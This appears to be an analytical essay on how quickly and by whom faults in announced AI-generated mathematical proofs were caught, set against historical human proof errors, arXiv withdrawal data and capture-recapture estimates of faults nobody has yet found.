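The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in that its statement is short and was already in Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Compiling the code can also be an obstacle. Buzzard had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

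OpenAI reports 300 formally proved main results in the October release, but Buzzard also found that Lean code covers fewer than that. He counts 290 results with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. The other 250 or so results at least have their main theorem stated in Lean, but Buzzard writes that nobody has yet systematically run the other tests on many of them.

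More mathematicians can now use Lean for their own work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions that let anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model verify a paper. Some mathematicians already trust the formal proof more than the text. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), which builds on an OpenAI manuscript, relies on the manuscript's Lean proof rather than its written argument.

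In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority. He says he does not know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof. His objection applies more strongly to a clean report from an AI checker, because Lean's kernel tests every step by fixed rules, while a checker like OSVerify can only report that it found no serious error.

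## What times to correction and finders show about expert detection

A reader may trust a proof because Lean accepted it, an AI checker found nothing wrong, or a specialist went through it. One way to compare these safeguards is by who caught the known faults and how fast. The table lists 14 episodes between August 2025 and November 2026 in which someone found a definite fault in an announced AI result.

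| Announced | Claim | Kind of failure | Time to correction | Finder | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 Pro's step-size bound | Rediscovery | Almost none (same thread) | Claimant (Bubeck) | Knew the revised paper |
| October 17, 2025 | Ten Erdős problems | Rediscovery | Under 1 day | Specialist (Bloom) | Knew what "open" means on his site |
| Late November 2025 | Erdős Problem 124 | Statement mismatch | About 1 day | Users of Bloom's site | Compared the wording with a 1996 paper |
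| December 25, 2025 | Erdős Problem 333 | Rediscovery | A few hours | Google DeepMind team with an AI system | Literature search |
| January 2026 | Erdős Problem 397 | Rediscovery | Unknown | Unknown | Match with a 2012 student test |
| January 2026 | Erdős Problem 281 | Rediscovery | Short, no exact figure | Site user (KoishiChan) | Combined two old theorems |
| January 2026 | Erdős Problem 935 | Rediscovery | At most 5 weeks | Amateur (van Doorn) | Recognized his own forum comment |
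| February 14, 2026 | OpenAI's proof for First Proof's Problem 2 | Flawed proof | About 2 days | Unknown | Official commentary and community analysis |
| August 1, 2026 | "No progress" for a decade before the non-sofic group | Overstated originality | At most 2 days | Specialists (Thom and colleagues) | Knew the 2019 theorem in the proof |
| August 1, 2026 | New idea in the sphere-packing proof | Overstated originality | 2 days | Specialist (Miller) | Recognized his own 2016 method |
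| September 8, 2026 | Lean code said to formalize the Navier–Stokes paper | Statement mismatch | 28 days | Specialists (Bastounis and colleagues) | Compared the code with the paper |
| October 6, 2026 | Weil classes and two dependent results | Flawed proof | Under 1 day | Unknown | Unknown |
| October 6, 2026 | Eleven OpenAI preprints | Flawed proofs, later repaired | Unknown | AI checker (OSVerify) | Automated reading, confirmed by experts |
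| October 6, 2026 | Lean code for about 290 results | Statement mismatch in about 38 | At most 6 weeks | Specialist (Buzzard) | Compared Lean statements with the papers |

The table leaves out objections that failed or that hold only on a literal reading, such as Nielsen's objection to the Connes counterexample and the charge that AlphaEvolve's matrix method was not new. It also leaves out errors in drafts and graded tests that nobody had announced as solutions. Eleven of the 14 episodes have a time to correction, or at least an upper limit, and their median is about two days.

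| Kind of failure | Episodes | With a time | Range | Finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | 6 | 4 | Almost none to 5 weeks | Claimant, specialist, amateur, site user, AI-assisted team, unknown |
| Overstated originality | 2 | 2 | Up to 2 days | Specialists |
| Statement mismatch | 3 | 3 | 1 day to 6 weeks | Specialists twice, site users once |
| Flawed proof | 3 | 2 | Under 1 day to 2 days | AI checker once, unknown twice |

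These groups are too small for their medians to mean much. The three statement mismatches have a median of 28 days, and one more mismatch caught in a day would cut that to about two weeks. The medians also depend on what counts as a separate case. If each of the ten problems in OpenAI's October 2025 announcement were one, the median for rediscoveries would be the time Bloom took to reply. Tao's wiki could provide a larger sample, since it lists 24 problems for which someone found comparable literature after an AI system had solved them. A patient reader could probably work out most of the times from the comments on Bloom's site.

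The flawed proofs are the most direct test of expert detection, but none of those in the table has a named human finder. OpenAI has not said who found the sign error or the error in its First Proof submission, and software found the mistakes in the eleven preprints. The specialists named in the table caught exaggerated claims of originality or differences between two versions of a statement. Lean caught none of the 14 faults, but such a table would rarely include faults caught by Lean, because claimants usually don't announce a proof that fails in it.

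### How long faults survived in human proofs

Long before AI systems wrote proofs, experts overlooked some errors for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. To free a color for a country with five neighbors, he swapped colors along two chains of countries. Each swap works by itself, but in 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which making both swaps gives two neighboring countries the same color. Mathematicians had accepted the proof for 11 years. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finally proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

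Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Only a small group of referees had the manuscript. One of them, Nick Katz, asked a question that led Wiles to a gap within about three months. Wiles acknowledged the gap publicly in December, so the time to correction was a little over five months. He repaired the proof with Richard Taylor in September 1994.

A much slower case involves Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won a Fields Medal. In 1990 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem that a certain kind of algebraic structure can represent the shape of any space, ignoring stretching and bending. Carlos Simpson posted a counterexample in 1998 but could not say which step of their proof was wrong. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. According to Nautilus, Voevodsky confirmed the error only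 in the autumn of 2013. The list of his papers on the Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page now includes a warning that the theorem is false. The time to correction was eight years, measured to Simpson's counterexample, but Voevodsky took another 15 years to agree with him. A short time to correction therefore does not guarantee that anyone has stopped relying on the result.

Experts can also find errors quickly. Norbert Blum, a computer scientist in Bonn, posted *A Solution of the P versus NP Problem* on August 11, 2017, claiming to settle whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. He withdrew it 19 days later, on August 30, with the comment that the proof was wrong. According to a report relayed in Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man*, a forum user had asked Alexander Razborov, whose work the proof built on, and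 Razborov had identified an error.

It took Blum until October 11 to explain precisely what had gone wrong, in *The mistake in “A Solution of the P versus NP Problem”* (Blum, 2017). He knew that one theorem in his proof had to be false because his method would have shown that computers cannot efficiently calculate a function Éva Tardos had studied, when in fact they can. A specialist who remembers such a test case can reject a long proof without reading most of it. Simpson did not have this advantage in 1998, because his counterexample was new and its validity was in dispute.

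### What arXiv withdrawals record

arXiv provides a broader sample than famous cases, which are a poor guide to ordinary papers. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 arXiv papers from all fields that authors or administrators had withdrawn by September 2024. They used GPT-4 to sort the withdrawal comments by reason. The largest group, 6,018 papers or about 40%, had critical errors, and many of their authors mentioned a mistake in a lemma or a gap they could not close.

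Rao and colleagues give withdrawal rates of 4.7% in combinatorics and 8.0% in differential geometry, compared with 1.3% in machine learning. The mathematical rates can't be typical of mathematics as a whole. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which develops a test for the novelty of theorems, reports only about 2,600 withdrawn mathematics papers from a search of arXiv. If those were 8% of the total, arXiv would contain 32,500 mathematics papers, about as many as Jin and colleagues collected from less than six months of 2026. Either the two fields have unusually high withdrawal rates or the two studies counted very differently.

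*Beyond Correctness* also searched the withdrawal comments for phrases such as "result was already known" and found 33 likely duplicates among the 2,600 papers, just over 1%. By comparison, six of the 14 AI episodes are rediscoveries. The search phrases would have missed many duplicates, and a human author who learns of an earlier proof may add a citation instead of withdrawing the paper. But AI claimants tend to work through lists of old questions, which are more likely to have an overlooked answer than questions from a specialist's current research.

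No published figure seems to exist for how long faulty mathematics papers typically stay on arXiv, although the site records the dates needed to calculate one. Retraction Watch's *Mathematician withdraws preprint* (2022) describes an author who withdrew a paper for a "crucial mistake" 24 years after first posting it. The earlier versions are still online with no notice of the withdrawal. The author did not explain the mistake to Retraction Watch, so it is unclear whether he had just discovered it or had known about it for years.

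*Slaying the Undead* (Joëts and Mignon, 2025) analyzed 25,480 retracted journal articles across all fields from 1923 to 2023. Journals took an average of 1,045 days, or nearly three years, to retract them, and the slowest retraction took 81 years. Many retractions are for misconduct or unreliable data, so this average is not a baseline for errors in proofs, but it shows how much a few very slow cases can matter.

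### Why short times can mislead

A fault has a time to correction only after someone has found it. Suppose companies announce 100 faulty proofs on the same day, and readers find half of the faults within a day but need three years to find the rest. Two months after the announcement, the record contains 50 corrections, all with a time of one day. The average over all 100 faults is about a year and a half, but nobody can calculate it yet because the other 50 proofs still look correct.

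Waiting helps only slowly. If companies announce 100 faulty proofs every year, then after four years the record contains 200 fast corrections and 50 slow ones, with an average of 220 days. If the number of faulty proofs starts at 100 and doubles every year, the record contains 750 fast corrections and the same 50 slow ones, and the average is only 69 days. The average is lower even though readers are no quicker, because the extra recent proofs add fast corrections immediately and slow ones only three years later. Correction therefore appears to speed up when the number of undetected faults is growing most.

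Retraction data include only articles that have already been retracted, so delays for recent articles would look short even if response times had not changed. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) covers articles published from 1980 to 2014 and finds a median retraction delay of two years. It interprets the shorter delays of recent years as a sign that scientists were responding faster than ever, but an article from 2012 could be in the data only if its journal had retracted it within about two years.

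The AI record covers only about 16 months. Of the five human cases described above, only Wiles's gap and Blum's error became public within 16 months of the announcement. A list with that limit would omit Kempe's error, the one Simpson found and the 24-year-old preprint, and mathematicians would seem to catch every faulty human proof within six months. The full list of human cases is biased toward slow detection, since historians remember Kempe's proof partly because it survived for so long. The two lists therefore don't show that people now catch faults in AI proofs faster than they used to catch faults in human ones.

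The time to correction also depends on how many people read the proof. If a careful reader has a 20% chance of noticing a certain error, then 20 equally skilled people reading independently have about a 99% chance that at least one of them will notice it. Blum's paper addressed a famous question with a million-dollar prize, so it had many expert readers within days, while an ordinary preprint may have one or two in its lifetime.

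Data on medical papers are consistent with this effect. *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* (2024) reports that retraction took an average of 7.7 months in the most influential quarter of journals and 12.6 months in the least influential quarter. One possible explanation is that the leading journals have more readers, though they may also investigate complaints faster.

Almost every announcement in the table of AI episodes came from a large company or concerned a problem on Bloom's site, where people were already watching. Jin and colleagues found 3,575 mathematics papers from March to August 2026 whose authors disclosed some use of AI. The table contains no ordinary research papers like these, so its median of two days doesn't apply to them.

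### Estimating the faults nobody has found

If two people check the same proofs independently, the overlap in the faults they find can help estimate how many they both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that one checker finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and six faults are on both lists. The second checker found six of the first checker's 12, or half. If the second checker also found half of all the faults there are, those 10 must be half of the total:

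12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together, the checkers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about four of the estimated 20 remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the lists shared four faults instead of six, the estimated total would be 30, and if they shared eight, it would be 15.

The method assumes that a fault the first checker misses is no harder than any other for the second checker to find. If both miss the same subtle faults, the estimate is too low. Suppose the proofs contain 40 faults, 20 plain and 20 too subtle for either checker to see. The lists could still have 12 and 10 entries with six in common. The formula would again give 20, which is right for the plain faults, but 24 faults would remain undetected instead of four.

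Two specialists with the same training may share a blind spot like this, and so may two AI checkers built on similar models. Twelve AI checks missed the same error in the Manin constant draft. Any two of them would have produced two empty lists. The formula gives no estimate from empty lists, and a careless reader might conclude from them that nothing was wrong. A specialist and an AI checker would make a better pair, as would checkers that use very different methods.

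Other mistakes make the estimate too high. False alarms lengthen one list without adding to the overlap, so someone has to confirm each reported fault before applying the formula. The checkers must also look for the same kind of fault. An expert on Lean definitions and a historian of number theory might both check the same proofs well and find none of the same faults.

A scan by one checker can suggest the scale of the problem, though it cannot support such an estimate. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used an AI system to examine more than 65,000 mathematics papers on arXiv and reported error rates from 3.6% to 13.6%, depending on the field. In category theory, the system reported errors in 6.1% of 3,720 papers, or about 227. In *To Err Is Human*, human experts confirmed 263 (83%) of 316 issues that an AI checker had flagged in machine-learning papers. If the same share of the flagged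 category theory papers contained real errors, there would be about 190 such papers. Many of the errors would probably be small slips that leave the theorem intact. Rivin's system also reported errors in seven papers by Euler, so some errors may have been in print for more than two centuries.

### Three ways to read the record

The short times may mean that experts still catch the mistakes that matter. Specialists responded to the most prominent announcements within days, and no AI result that they publicly endorsed is known to have later turned out to be fatally wrong. For example, nine mathematicians vouched for the unit distance counterexample in May 2026, and it still stands. Referees in First Proof's second round caught the proof that confused "almost every" with "every".

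This evidence is weaker than it looks, because experts had help in most of these cases. Lean had already accepted the ten August results, so specialists only had to judge their meaning and originality. The First Proof referees had a correct human proof to consult. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about polynomial maps, and Liu reports that the proof assistant Isabelle confirmed it within a day. A counterexample of that kind is an explicit formula, so checking it is mostly calculation. None of these cases tests whether a specialist working alone would find a subtle error in a long AI proof. The optimistic reading would be hard to defend if several proofs that specialists had approved later failed in Lean, or if a fatal error emerged in a result that people had used for years.

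The short times are also consistent with people catching only the easy faults. Most of the finders in the table remembered a paper, searched for one or compared two texts. Few had to follow a long argument to find a false step. Eight of the 11 episodes with a time took about two days or less, and an error as hard to notice as Kempe's could not yet be in the record. Experts also failed about half of the AI proofs they graded in First Proof, while OpenAI withdrew fewer than 1% of its October manuscripts. The manuscripts had gone through more selection, but the difference is large enough that many faults may remain undiscovered.

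Formalizing proofs that are already public would test this explanation. More than 400 of the October manuscripts came out without a formal proof of the main result. If someone chose 100 of them at random and managed to formalize all 100, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the whole group were wrong, and it would be hard to argue that hidden errors are common. If ten failed at steps that readers had accepted, the pessimistic explanation would be much stronger. The sample has to be random because people would otherwise formalize the easiest manuscripts first. Someone would also have to investigate each failed attempt, since it may only mean that Mathlib lacks a definition.

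On a third reading, AI systems and a few volunteers are taking over the job of finding faults. The best evidence is in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). The team spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main theorems in 50 papers from the Annals, a leading journal. Mathematicians with experience in Lean reviewed each statement in depth. The team then audited the statements with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. By early October 2026, about six weeks after the statements went online, nobody had found another mistake.

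The audits also found that seven of the published theorems were false as written because an assumption was missing. In one, an upper bound contains the factor log ℓ, where ℓ is a whole number. If ℓ is 1, the bound is 0, but the quantity it bounds is positive. Requiring ℓ to be at least 2 fixes the theorem. Authors and referees overlook such conditions because specialists assume them without thinking, and most of these slips are harmless to a human reader. The 11 mistakes in the Lean statements are more worrying, because careful people were looking for that kind of fault. FormalConjectures, a larger collection of Lean statements, has needed 511 fixes for 3,604 statements, or about one for every seven.

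These were faults in statements, not in proofs, but OSVerify's discoveries in the eleven preprints support the same conclusion. Its speed and availability do too. Liu estimates that OSVerify takes one to five hours to check a paper, while Greiffenhagen's interviewees said a human referee takes eight to ten, and researchers can start a run whenever they like.

The human work on Erdős problems depends on very few people. One site user, KoishiChan, combined the two old theorems that answer Problem 281. Van Doorn, who recognized the construction for Problem 935, is the fourth most active commenter on Bloom's site and works for a customer service company, according to Quanta Magazine. If a few of these people lost interest, as Tao has partly done, rediscoveries could stay on the list of new results for much longer.

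Specialists still do some of this work. Browning and colleagues reviewed each of the audits' findings, and human experts confirmed the mistakes that OSVerify had found. Miller and Thom recognized ideas from their own papers. The finders of the sign error and the First Proof error are unknown. If OpenAI disclosed that outside specialists had found both errors without AI, two of the three episodes with flawed proofs would have human finders instead of none.

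All three readings could be partly right. Specialists may remain good at recognizing a borrowed idea while software takes over routine calculations, and both may miss some subtle errors.

### Measurements that would warn of failing detection

Planted errors would give the clearest warning that expert detection was getting worse if researchers repeated the test every year and gave specialists the altered proofs as ordinary refereeing work. The specialists would agree beforehand that their work might include such tests. A fall from 80% of errors found one year to 60% two years later would show a decline, provided the errors were equally difficult to find. The test needs a fair number of errors because, with only 25, the measured rate can easily be eight percentage points too high or too low by chance, compared with four points for 100 errors.

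The errors also need to be realistic. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open language models and a benchmark for finding issues in mathematics papers, warns that inserted errors can be "esoteric or unnatural". Specialists might notice an artificial error because it looks out of place, or miss one that no author or model would make. Researchers could use errors that models have made, such as those in proofs that First Proof's referees rejected, but they would have to choose specialists who had not seen the original proofs.

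A rising share of faults that only AI finds would be another warning, but an ambiguous one. In the study by Browning and colleagues, the audits found mistakes in 22% of the statements after experts had finished. If that figure rose to 40% in a similar study, the experts might have become less careful, or the AI systems might have improved. To see whether the rate at which experts find faults had fallen, experts and AI systems would have to check the same material separately and record their findings before comparing them.

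It would be more serious if people began to find faults only after others had built on the results. To track this, someone could count the papers that depended on each faulty theorem when its fault became public. For the manuscript on Weil classes the count was two, and both papers were a day old and from the same release. If typical counts rose to five or ten papers by other authors, errors would be getting past the readers with the most reason to check. The count should include only papers that need the theorem, because many citations are just background. Formal proofs that depend on the theorem need separate treatment, because a Lean proof can use a false theorem only by assuming it.

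Times to correction would be more useful if researchers started from the announcements instead of the corrections. They could list every AI proof announced in a given month and record what share had a known fault after 30 days, one year and three years. Comparing the 30-day shares for different months would give old and new proofs the same amount of time for faults to be found. If the share fell, the proofs might have improved or fewer people might be reading them, so researchers would also need to record how many of the proofs had at least one careful human reader.

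Most of this depends on records that claimants could easily keep. Jiang and colleagues recommend that evaluations of AI mathematics include the history of reviews and human interventions as well as the final proof. For a withdrawn proof, that history should include the date of the first report, its source (a specialist, an amateur, the claimant or an AI checker) and the step that failed. If OpenAI added this information to its existing log, the table would have two fewer unknown finders.
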